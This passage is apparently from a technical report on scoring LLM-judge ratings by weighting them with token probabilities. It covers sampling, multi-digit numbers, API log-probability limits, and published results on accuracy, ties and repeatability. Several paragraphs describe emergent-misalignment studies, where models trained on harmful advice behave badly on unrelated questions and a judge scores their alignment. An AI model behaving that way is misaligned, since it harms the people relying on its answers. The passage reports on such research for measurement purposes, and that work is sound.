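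The standard deviation of the score distribution distinguishes the two cases. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. It equals 2, the largest possible value on this scale, for the even split between 1 and 5, and 0 when all the probability is on 3. It is 0.78 for explanation A and 0.68 for explanation B. Reporting it with the weighted score requires no further calls to the model, because both are calculated from the same five probabilities.

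Like any average of ratings, the weighted score also treats the steps of the scale as equal. Suppose the judge puts all its probability on 4 for one explanation and splits it evenly between 3 and 5 for another. Both have a weighted score of 4. But if the step from 4 to 5 represents twice as much quality as the step from 3 to 4, a 5 should count as 6, and the second explanation should score 4.5. If the step from 3 to 4 is larger, the first explanation should score higher.

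The ranking of explanations A and B doesn't depend on equal steps between ratings. For every rating on the scale, B is at least as likely as A to get that rating or higher. For example, the probability of at least a 4 is 0.90 for B and 0.70 for A. B therefore has the higher average for any five values that increase from the worst level to the best. The same check on other pairs of explanations can show whether their rankings depend on equal steps.

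### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities when Liu and colleagues tested it in 2023, so they asked it for each rating 20 times and used the share of answers that gave each number to estimate its probability. If 11 of the 20 answers are 4, the estimate of p(4) is 0.55. The average of the 20 answers is the estimated weighted score.

This estimate varies from one set of samples to the next. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is the standard deviation of the score distribution divided by the square root of the number of samples. With 20 samples, this is 0.78 / √20, or about 0.17, for explanation A and about 0.15 for B. B's true score is 0.44 higher than A's, so B would usually get the higher estimate, but A would tie or score higher about 4% of the time. Reducing A's standard error to 0.05 would take about 240 samples.

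Sampling is least effective at breaking ties for the confident judges described above, whose ratings tie most often. If a judge gives 98% of its probability to 4 and 2% to 5, there is a 67% chance that all 20 samples are 4s. Two such explanations would often tie at exactly 4, even though their log-probabilities might differ.

The sampling settings also affect the average. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, A's average would rise from 3.79 to 3.89. They also set top_p to 1, which allows every token. A lower value limits the model to the most probable tokens that together reach that share of the probability. At 0.9, the model would never give A a 1 or a 2, and the average would again be about 3.89.

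A single request to OpenAI's chat completion interface can return up to 128 sampled answers, according to the reference page *Create chat completion*. The interface also lets users add a fixed amount to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding the same large amount to the five rating tokens makes the model choose among them while keeping their relative probabilities, which has the same effect as renormalisation. It also has the same drawback, since a judge that was about to refuse would now give a rating.

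### Larger scales and numbers that split

On a scale from 1 to 10, some models write "10" as two tokens, "1" and "0". Suppose such a judge has a 70% chance of writing 9 and a 30% chance of writing 10. Using only the first token gives a score of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6, but the correct score is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 10 = 9.3.

When a rating spans several tokens, its probability is the product of the token probabilities along the sequence. The probability of "10" is the probability of "1" times the probability of "0" once the model has written "1". The probability of a rating of 1 is the probability of "1" times the probability that the number then ends. On a scale from 0 to 100, this can require the second-token probabilities after every possible first digit, and a third-token probability for 100.

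Researchers who study emergent misalignment use a weighted score on a 0 to 100 scale. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained models on harmful advice and asked them open questions, such as what they would do as world leader. GPT-4o rated each answer for coherence and for alignment, meaning how well the answer fits with human values. Each score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability GPT-4o gave each one. If it puts 60% on 30 and 40% on 40, the score is 34. GPT-4o has a single token for each whole number up to 100, so the probabilities at one token position are enough to calculate the score.

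An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes garbled text. Because of the alignment cutoff, the choice between the weighted score and the modal score can change the verdict. If the judge puts 70% on 20 and 30% on 60, the modal score of 20 is below the cutoff, but the weighted score is 32. Saxena argues that the weighted score is more reliable because it includes the judge's uncertainty. The squared-error argument does not settle which score is better here, because the relevant quantity for a cutoff is the probability of a rating below 30.

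Other researchers have used different judge models. *Position* (2026) used GPT-4o mini with the same cutoffs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model the researchers ran themselves, with the same instructions and nearly the same cutoffs. Qwen2.5 writes numbers one digit at a time, so researchers cannot read the probability of 34 from a single token position, as they can with GPT-4o. The paper does not compare misalignment rates from different rounds of judging, partly because they come from separate judge runs. All three papers rate answers to open questions, not explanations checked against evidence.

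The longer scale is also limited by how many log-probabilities an interface returns. OpenAI returns at most 20 per token position, and sometimes fewer than requested. Twenty are plenty for five ratings and their variants, but they cover at most a fifth of the 101 possible scores from 0 to 100. *Position* computes its average from these 20 tokens.

Renormalising over the visible ratings gives an error equal to the missing share of the probability times the distance between the average of the visible ratings and the average of the missing ones. If 3% of the probability is missing, the score can be off by at most 0.12 on a scale from 1 to 5. On the longer scale, with a visible average of 34, the same 3% can shift the score by about 2 points, enough to matter for answers near a cutoff of 30.

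Using only the 20 most probable tokens is harmless when the list of possible answers is short. Gulati and Wunder recalculated their YES and NO scores this way, and AUROC changed by less than 0.0001. At most 7 of 4,883 cases had neither verdict among the 20 tokens. A judge rating from 1 to 5 should behave much the same, though Gulati and Wunder did not test one.

### Which models return log-probabilities in late 2026

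The direct method works with fewer leading commercial models than it used to, mainly because many current models reason, writing text for themselves before they answer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless reasoning effort is set to "none", which some of the models do not allow.

| Model | Log-probabilities | Temperature and top_p |
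|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 3 series | No | Not on the latest general-use models |
| Open models run on one's own hardware | Yes, for every token | Yes |

A researcher who wants a weighted score from an OpenAI model therefore has to choose between token probabilities and reasoning. OpenAI describes one of the two models without a "none" setting as its most intelligent. It still listed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the judges in several of the studies above, without a shutdown date. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4, which OpenAI had said it would shut down on October 23, 2026, so their main experiment probably can no longer be repeated exactly.

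Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini models and later withdrew them from newer ones. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers. In 2026, users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests that used to work now failed with an error message that the model did not support log-probabilities. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug in another thread on the same forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a manual, but this one is consistent with the error message. J_Kvt also reported that the feature still worked with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

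Researchers can still sample ratings from models that don't return log-probabilities, but they have less control over the sampling. Google's Japanese-language Firebase guide, *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, lists temperature, top-P and the number of candidate answers among the settings that the latest general-use Gemini models no longer support. With these models, researchers have to resend the whole prompt for every sample. They also cannot set the temperature to 1, so the share of samples with each rating estimates that rating's probability under the provider's settings.

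Open models avoid these restrictions because whoever runs them can read every logit. Gulati and Wunder used three models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. However, a smaller judge may be worse at following the evidence, and weighting cannot correct that.

Even when a model returns log-probabilities after reasoning, they reflect only the reasoning in that attempt. Suppose a judge reasons about explanation A and, in three out of ten attempts, notices that the report does not connect the backups to the disk. It gives a 3 in those attempts and a 4 in the others, so its average over many attempts is 3.7. But once the judge has written that A deserves a 4, the probability of the token "4" is close to 1, and the weighted score from that attempt is about 4.0. Sampling the reasoning and the rating together many times and averaging the ratings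 recovers the 3.7, but each sample requires generating a full answer.

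## Whether weighted scores are better than single ratings

Weighted scores usually agree with human judgments slightly better than the model's single most likely rating does, mostly because they break ties. Nearly all the evidence concerns summaries and chatbot answers, so it applies only indirectly to explanations.

### G-Eval's own test

Liu and colleagues scored the SummEval summaries both ways. In the table, consistency means consistency with the source article, the criterion closest to support.

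| Correlation with human ratings | GPT-3.5, single rating | GPT-3.5, weighted | GPT-4, single rating | GPT-4, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman, average of four criteria | 0.346 | 0.401 | 0.502 | 0.514 |
| Spearman, consistency only | 0.361 | 0.386 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| Kendall, average of four criteria | 0.317 | 0.320 | 0.446 | 0.418 |

Weighting helped GPT-3.5 much more than GPT-4. Part of the difference may be because the researchers estimated GPT-4's probabilities from 20 sampled answers, which adds random error. Both models gained little in consistency.

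For GPT-4, Kendall's tau fell. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that ties had inflated the figure for single ratings.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person ranks 16 explanations, which form 120 pairs. A judge rates ten of them 4, three of them 3, and one each 1, 2 and 5, so 48 pairs tie. It puts 60 of the other 72 pairs in the right order and 12 in the wrong order. The tie-adjusted version of tau, the default in common statistics software, divides the difference by the square root of the pairs the judge separates times the pairs the person separates:

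> tau = (60 − 12) / √(72 × 120) = 0.52

Weighted scores now separate the 48 tied pairs and get 29 right and 19 wrong. This is better than guessing, but tau falls:

> tau = (89 − 31) / 120 = 0.48

The single ratings had a higher tau because the adjustment for ties partly discounts the pairs that the judge rated equally. To raise this version of tau, the weighted scores would have to order about 65% of those tied pairs correctly. The simple version, which always divides by all 120 pairs, would rise from 0.40 to 0.48. The weighted scores may therefore carry more information even if their tau is lower.

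### How much of the gain comes from ties

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, ran a much larger comparison with GPT-4o and three small open models as judges. They used 2,985 pairs of chatbot answers from the RewardBench collection and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. In each pair, one answer was better than the other. In the pointwise format, the judge rated each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher score won. A correct choice earned one point and a tie earned half a point. The researchers also tested two pairwise formats. Across all formats, the weighted score was more accurate than the modal score in 92 of 120 cases.

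The table shows pointwise accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

| Judge | Modal, no written reasoning | Weighted, no written reasoning | Modal, after written reasoning | Weighted, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 64.6 |

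When judges gave no written reasoning, weighting raised accuracy by 4.0 to 9.4 points. For the two judges whose tie rates the paper reports, almost all of the gain came from pairs where the modal scores tied. A tie counts as half correct. GPT-4o's modal scores tied on 17% of pairs, and its weighted scores picked the better answer in 72% of those, which adds 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 points, out of a total gain of 4.0. Llama's modal scores tied on 35% of pairs, and its weighted scores were right on 69% of those, which adds 6.7 points out of 7.1. On pairs without a tie, the two methods were about equally accurate.

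Gulati and Wunder left the bare YES or NO verdict out of their main comparison because it produces so many ties that it discards most of the ranking information in the probabilities.

Ties should be even more common on a five-level scale than on a nine-level one, so weighting could help more on the five-level scale. But it helps only people who want to rank explanations. Someone who accepts every explanation rated 4 or higher doesn't need to know which of two 4s is better.

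If the score has to be a whole number, rounding the weighted score was more accurate on RewardBench than taking the modal score. Rounding to the nearest whole number gave 85.2% accuracy for GPT-4o and 75.0% for Llama, compared with 84.0% and 72.2% for the modal score.

### Conflicts between ratings and comparisons

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's ratings of two answers conflict with its choice between them in a direct comparison. The paper counted a conflict whenever the ratings and the comparison ranked the answers differently, including when the ratings tied but the comparison did not, or the reverse.

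In the TrustJudge method, the judge rates on a scale from 1 to 100, and the researchers convert the weighted average to the original scale. TrustJudge also tests weighting on the ordinary five-point scale, as G-Eval does. The table gives the percentage of conflicts.

| Judge | Single rating | Weighted, five points | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65 | 29.50 | 29.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73 | 25.31 | 23.75 |
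| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32 | 15.77 | 14.89 |
| GPT-4o | 27.95 | 23.18 | 22.60 |

For Llama 3.1 70B, conflicts fell by 8.4 percentage points. Weighting on the five-point scale alone reduced them by 7.6 points, and the finer scale accounts for at most the remaining 0.9. Even that is uncertain, because the researchers did not renormalise the probabilities in the five-point version.

The finer scale can still be useful. In a further test, which appears to apply each change to single ratings separately, the 100-point scale reduced Llama 3.1 70B's conflicts to 17.94% and weighting reduced them to 17.08%. For the other three judges in that test, the scale helped more than weighting did. Both changes break ties, so whichever is applied second has fewer ties left to break.

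A finer scale does not reliably replace weighting. When Wang, Zhang and Choi increased the scale from 9 levels to 99, GPT-4o's modal scores tied on 20% of pairs instead of 17%, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Llama's modal scores tied less often, but their accuracy barely changed.

Fewer conflicts also do not mean more accurate ratings, because a judge that overrates long answers in both formats would rarely contradict itself. Wang, Song and colleagues checked which score came closer to a human-verified rating on the five-point scale. With the two strongest judges, TrustJudge's score was closer than the single rating in about half of cases (50.3% for GPT-4o and 51.8% for Llama 3.1 70B). It was closer in 56.8% of cases with Llama 3.1 8B and 45.4% with Llama 3.2 3B.

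### A problem in the TrustJudge equation

The paper's equation for the score cannot be right as printed. It applies softmax to the probabilities of the ratings, although softmax is meant for logits or log-probabilities. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so raising e to those powers gives numbers between 1 and 2.72, and the result is far too flat. A judge that is certain of a 5 on a five-point scale would end up with this share on 5:

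> e¹ / (e¹ + 4 × e⁰) = 2.72 / 6.72 = 0.40

Each of the other four ratings would get 0.15, and the score would be 3.51. If the model were certain of a 1, the score would be 2.49, so every score would fall between these two values. In the server example, explanation A would score 3.16 instead of 3.79, and B would score 3.25 instead of 4.23. The conversion from the 100-point scale has a separate error. It multiplies by 4/99 without adding an offset, so a 100 becomes 4.04.

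The printed equation keeps explanations A and B in the same order. The conflict measure depends only on order, so the published conflict rates could look normal whichever calculation produced them. But under that equation, a cutoff at 4 would reject nearly every explanation.

The equation is probably a mistake, because an appendix defines the score as an ordinary weighted average and the project's public repository describes it the same way. Anyone who reuses the method can test the code by assigning a probability of 1 to the rating 5, which should give a score of 5.

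### Agreement with human ratings from 1 to 5

Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from rating one explanation. *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is closer to rating. It compared judges' scores with human ratings from 1 to 5 on three collections of chatbot answers. The table shows the Spearman correlation, averaged over the collections.

| Judge | Modal, direct | Weighted, direct | Modal, after reasoning | Weighted, after reasoning |
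|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.514 | 0.551 | 0.526 | 0.544 |
| InternLM3 8B | 0.395 | 0.479 | 0.438 | 0.457 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.475 | 0.509 | 0.474 | 0.488 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.497 | 0.535 | 0.499 | 0.524 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.327 | 0.401 | 0.446 | 0.458 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.224 | 0.240 | 0.304 | 0.314 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.533 | 0.511 |

Weighting helped six of the seven judges and hurt Llama 3.3 70B, the largest open model in the test. Yet that model's average Pearson correlation rose slightly, from 0.541 to 0.546. This may be because the model puts nearly all its probability on one rating, so its weighted scores cluster tightly around whole numbers. Scores of 3.998 and 4.001 are practically equal for Pearson's r, but Spearman's rho uses ranks, and the two answers can be hundreds of places apart if many others fall between them. If such differences are mostly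 noise, using them to break ties between single ratings makes the ranking worse.

Weighting can also bring the scores themselves closer to human ratings. A weighted average is meant to reduce the mean squared error, which fell from 0.112 to 0.092 for Llama 3.1 8B on one of the collections.

In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on five scales, from 1–3 up to 1–100. Six small open models rated summaries, chatbot replies, translations and written reasoning. In most runs, weighted scores correlated better with human ratings than modal scores did. Each of the five scales performed best for at least one of the 30 combinations of judge and dataset.

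The researchers left out runs in which the rank correlation is undefined, for example because a judge gave every text the same score. This probably makes the modal score look more reliable than it is, because it is far more likely than a weighted average to be identical for every text.

They also trained a small model to predict human ratings from the six judges' outputs, and varied how much of each output it received.

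| Information from each judge | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Modal score | 0.263 |
| Weighted score | 0.310 |
| Both scores | 0.367 |
| Several summaries of the distribution, such as its spread | 0.378 |

The difference between using both scores and using the fuller summaries was not statistically significant. The two scores together did better than either alone, perhaps because the gap between them shows whether the rest of the probability leans toward higher or lower ratings. In the server example, A's weighted score is below its modal score of 4, and B's is above it. A researcher who already has the probabilities can report both scores without running the model again.

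### How written reasoning changes the distribution

Many prompts ask the judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a rating. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this makes the score distribution much narrower. For GPT-4o's pointwise ratings on RewardBench, the average standard deviation was 10.3% of the scale's length without written reasoning and 3.9% with it. On a 1 to 5 scale, that would be a drop from about 0.41 points to 0.16. The researchers attribute this to the judge committing to one line of argument.

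Weighting makes little difference when the distribution over ratings is narrow. With MT-Bench and the four parts of RewardBench counted separately, the weighted score beat the modal score in 19 of 20 pointwise comparisons without written reasoning, but in only 14 of 20 with it. Leaving out the reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points for the weighted score and 1.4 for the modal score. The effect was small for GPT-4o, whose modal score was slightly more accurate with reasoning.

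Reasoning helped small judge models more when they had to name the better of two answers without scoring them. Without reasoning, Prometheus 2's accuracy on MT-Bench in that format fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that small models need the reasoning to handle two texts at once.

Reasoning before rating may not always make pointwise ratings worse. In the data from Lai and colleagues, three of the seven judges had a higher weighted correlation after reasoning than without it. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 0.401 to 0.458, although the same model lost 6.6 points on RewardBench. Differences in the prompts, texts or measures of success could explain why the two experiments disagree. In both experiments, weighting helped less after reasoning. Averaged over the seven judges, it raised the correlation by 0.037 for direct ratings and by 0.011 for ratings after reasoning.

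A judge's probability can also be split between ratings even after it writes out its reasoning. The *TrustJudge* prompt requires a short explanation before the rating, but in one example from Wang, Song and colleagues, the judge still put 62% of its probability on 3 and 38% on 4.

Reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, could behave differently. Wang, Song and colleagues tested one, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its single ratings conflicted with its comparisons 58.75% of the time, about twice as often as for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Weighting reduced this to 53.63%, and the full method reduced it to 49.28%. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge. One small model from early 2025 is weak evidence about current reasoning models, most of which don't return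 the log-probabilities that weighting requires.

Wang, Zhang and Choi used only one reasoning text for each judgment, which they list as a limitation. Their result therefore doesn't show whether averaging the ratings from ten attempts would beat a direct weighted score by enough to justify the extra computation.

### Risk-averse scores and inner layers

Besides the mean, Wang, Zhang and Choi tried scores that penalise the chance of a low rating. One subtracts the downside deviation from the weighted score. This deviation is calculated like a standard deviation, except that ratings above the mean count as zero distance from it. In the server example, it is 0.60 for explanation A and 0.50 for B, which lowers their scores to 3.19 and 3.73. The gap between them grows from 0.44 to 0.54 because more of A's probability lies on low ratings.

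On RewardBench this raised accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. On MT-Bench it made almost no difference. A harsher method takes the first percentile of the judge's distribution, which is the lowest rating where the probabilities, added up from 1, reach at least 1%. It gives A a 1 and B a 2. It did better than the modal score for both judges but worse than the weighted score.

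The caution of weighted scores suits someone who would rather reject a supported explanation than accept an unsupported one. But the measured gains are too small to recommend weighted scores on accuracy alone, and they rely on small probabilities that may be poorly estimated.

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one determines the next token. Lai and colleagues looked for information in the earlier layers too. Their method, LAGER, works in four steps.

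1. Take the model's internal state at each layer, at the point where the rating is due.
2. Convert each state into logits for the five ratings, using the same conversion that the model applies to its last layer.
3. Add up the logits across layers, with a weight for each layer.
4. Apply softmax and take the weighted average of the ratings.

Lai and colleagues tuned the layer weights once for each model, on a small set of human ratings, and left the model itself unchanged. Without written reasoning, the average correlation rose from 0.479 with ordinary weighting to 0.522 for InternLM3 8B, and from 0.479 to 0.572 for Llama 3.3 70B, which ordinary weighting had hurt. The last layer's ratings therefore seem to be the problem for Llama, and they suggest that a last layer specialised in predicting the next token loses some of the finer detail.

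The tuning matters for some models. With equal weights for all layers, InternLM3's correlation fell to 0.416, below the result from the last layer alone. The method also requires access to every layer, so it works only with open models.

### Pooling several judges

A researcher with several judges can combine their distributions before calculating a score. For each rating, *JudgeMoE* raises each judge's probability to a power that reflects the judge's weight, multiplies the results, and then renormalises across the ratings. A small trained model sets the weights for each text.

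Multiplying the judges' probabilities favors ratings that all of them consider likely, but it also lets any one judge nearly veto a rating by giving it a very low probability. Suppose five judges put 60% on a 5 and 40% on a 4, while a sixth puts 0.1% on a 5 and 99.9% on a 4. A simple average gives the 5 a probability of 50%, while multiplying with equal weights gives it 31%.

Liu, James and colleagues compared the options on five datasets, each with a 1 to 5 and a 1 to 10 scale. Pooling six judges with equal weights gave a mean Spearman correlation of 0.304, lower than the 0.341 of the best single judge, which the researchers picked in hindsight for each dataset and scale. The trained weights gave 0.383. Their advantage over the best single judge was not statistically clear at first, but it held up on average when the researchers added six more combinations of dataset and scale.

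The gain is limited because the judges make similar mistakes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.78. If m judges have errors of equal size and any two of them have an error correlation of r, averaging their scores leaves this share of the error variance:

> r + (1 − r) / m

When the errors of six judges correlate at r = 0.78, averaging their ratings removes about 18% of the error variance of a single judge. Adding more judges could raise this to at most 22%. If the errors were independent, averaging six judges' ratings would remove 83%.

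The figure of 0.78 may overstate how alike the judges are. An error here is the difference between a judge's score and the human rating, so an odd human rating counts as an error for all six judges. Even so, rewording the prompt does not produce independent opinions. When the researchers added judgments from the same two models with two other prompts, the average error correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.85 and the pooled result got slightly worse.

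A single larger model may be a better use of money than a pool of small judges. Across four combinations of dataset and scale, the average correlation was 0.571 for DeepSeek-V3.2 alone, 0.536 for Qwen2.5 72B, and 0.497 for the pool.

One of the *JudgeMoE* datasets does contain explanations. Its 151 items explain how two sentences are related, such as why the second follows from the first. The judges were prompted to rate the overall quality of the reasoning, including its correctness and completeness, rather than support alone. On the 1 to 5 scale, the correlation with human ratings was 0.264 for the best single judge, 0.298 for the equally weighted pool and 0.287 for the trained pool. With so few items, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.16 in either direction, so the data are insufficient to rank the three methods. The low correlations still suggest that small judges may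 agree only weakly with people about explanations.

### Where weighting does nothing

Weighting makes no difference when a judge puts all its probability on one rating, even if that rating is wrong. If the judge fails to detect the unsupported claim about the backups in explanation A and puts all its probability on 5, the weighted score is also 5.

Weighting also does not remove a general tendency to rate too high. For Llama 3.1 8B, Lai and colleagues found that weighted scores, like modal scores, leaned towards the top of the scale compared with human ratings.

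Results also vary with the kind of text. Wang, Song and colleagues broke down their conflict rates by subject for three judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On mathematics, the average conflict rate was slightly higher with weighted five-point scores (20.1%) than with single ratings (19.4%). On writing tasks, weighting raised Qwen2.5 7B's conflict rate from 21% to 30%. These breakdowns use 120 prompts across eight subjects, so individual figures are unreliable, but they give no reason to assume that weighting helps on every task.

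A weighted score can also fail without producing an error. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used a Qwen2.5 judge that writes numbers one digit at a time, so a calculation based on the first token would have turned a coherence score of 85 into 8. The program would then have rejected every answer for falling below the minimum for coherence. The researchers noticed this before they scored anything and went back to single ratings in a fixed output format, accepting that the judge mostly returned round numbers.

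## How far a judge repeats its own scores

A probability-weighted score removes the randomness of sampling the rating token, but other things can still change the score when a judge rates the same explanation again.

- Random sampling: above temperature 0, the model draws its rating at random from the score distribution.
- The reasoning text: a judge that reasons first can write a different argument each time, and the rating follows the argument.
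- The wording of the prompt: two researchers who want to measure the same quality will ask for it differently.
- The model version: providers update and retire models, so the judge behind a familiar name can change.

Rerunning a judge on an identical request shows how much its scores vary because of sampling and reasoning. The wording and the model version stay fixed, so a judge can give the same score on every rerun and still give a different one after a small change to the wording or a model upgrade.

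### What weighting removes

The law of total variance splits the variation between runs into two parts.

> total variance = average variance within each reasoning text + variance between the means of the reasoning texts

Suppose the judge is equally likely to write either of two reasoning texts about explanation A. One text mentions the missing link between the backups and the disk, and ratings after it average 3. Ratings after the other text average 4. In both cases, the judge puts 90% of its probability on the average rating and 5% on each neighbouring one, so the variance after each text is 0.1. The two averages each lie 0.5 from the overall mean of 3.5, which adds a variance of 0.25 between the texts, for a total of 0.35.

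Weighting replaces the randomly drawn rating with the mean of the score distribution that follows the reasoning text, which is either 3 or 4. This removes the variance of 0.1 from drawing the rating but leaves the 0.25 from differences in the reasoning, so the standard deviation between runs falls only from 0.59 to 0.50. Averaging two ordinary ratings from separate runs would give a lower variance, 0.175, but requires a second run. Written reasoning also tends to narrow the score distribution, so weighting may remove even less variance. If a judge writes no reasoning, there is only one mean, and weighting removes all the variation due to sampling.

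*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the same law to language models' test scores. Asking each question K times and averaging the scores divides the variance within questions by K. Scoring with token probabilities removes this variance completely, but only if the model answers without a chain of thought.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and the same reasoning applies to judges. Suppose a judge gives one explanation a 51% chance of a 4 and a 49% chance of a 5, and another the reverse. At temperature 0, the first always gets a 4 and the second always gets a 5. These scores are perfectly repeatable, but they differ by a full point, while the probability-weighted scores would be 4.49 and 4.51.

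### Three runs of the same judge

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each on the same texts, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, a collection of news summaries, the judges decided whether each summary was consistent with its article. Of the study's tasks, this is the closest to rating support. On MT-Bench, they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across each judge's three runs, followed by its accuracy on SummaC in percent, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries.

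| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

No judge reached the usual threshold of 0.8 on either task. Even Qwen3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

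Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling, which makes the output repeatable, hurts accuracy. The evidence for this is thin, because the losses were between 0.2 and 0.7 points, no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Adding worked examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed repeatability. Every alpha stayed within 0.015 of its original value, though two of the three judges were already reasoning models.

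The judges also rated SummEval summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria, with prompts much like those of G-Eval. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 repeated their ratings well for coherence and consistency with the article. All three judges had very low alphas for fluency, the only criterion on which Llama did best. A single repeatability figure for a judge can therefore be misleading, and anyone using a judge to rate support should measure its repeatability on support.

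### Fifty runs of the same judge

In Yagubyan's experiment, with 50 runs per question, verdicts were much less stable on some questions than on others. The flip rate is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the most common one for that question. For pairwise comparisons it averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, but the medians were 4% and 6%. Around 30% of the questions never flipped, and another 28% had flip rates above 20%. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate was 56%, so its most common verdict appeared in 44% of runs. The share could be below half because a tie was a third option.

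These rates probably overstate how often a judge changes its verdict in everyday use, because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality. The order of the two answers also varied between runs, which may have caused some of the flips.

At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, which still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan also tried a second prompt with the same meaning on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. On a close question, a majority of 20 runs can change by chance, so the wording may not explain all five changes.

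The results for pointwise ratings, where the judges scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, are more relevant to explanations. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Yagubyan also reports the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than noise. It was 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini.

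Noise of this size limits how well a judge can agree with people. If the random errors are independent of the human ratings, the judge's correlation with those ratings cannot exceed the square root of the intraclass correlation. For a single run of GPT-4o mini on these answers, this limit is about 0.76.

### Small changes to the prompt

Choi and colleagues tested the effect of wording by making three altered copies of each judge prompt. One had typing errors in five words, one had three extra line breaks, and one replaced five words with synonyms. Seven models rated the same texts with all four versions at temperature 0.

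The researchers analysed the ratings with the graded response model, the earlier model of hidden quality and rating thresholds. In this model, a text's quality is the same for every version of the prompt, but each version has its own thresholds and its own sharpness. If typing errors in the prompt make a judge stricter, the thresholds rise and the texts' quality stays the same.

Choi and colleagues derive two figures from the model. The first, prompt consistency, starts from the texts that share a rating and measures how much their hidden quality varies. It then measures how much this spread differs between the four prompts, relative to its average. Lower is better, and the researchers accept values up to 0.10. The second figure, marginal reliability, compares the variance of the estimated qualities with the uncertainty of the estimates:

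> marginal reliability = variance of estimates / (variance of estimates + average uncertainty)

They accept values of at least 0.70. The table shows both figures for the two criteria closest to support, with G-Eval prompts.

| Judge | Consistency with article: prompt consistency | Consistency with article: reliability | Groundedness of chat replies: prompt consistency | Groundedness of chat replies: reliability |
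|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

Only GPT-4o met both standards on both criteria. The paper's text describes reliability on SummEval as high for every criterion, but four of the seven judges had reliability below 0.70 when rating consistency with the article.

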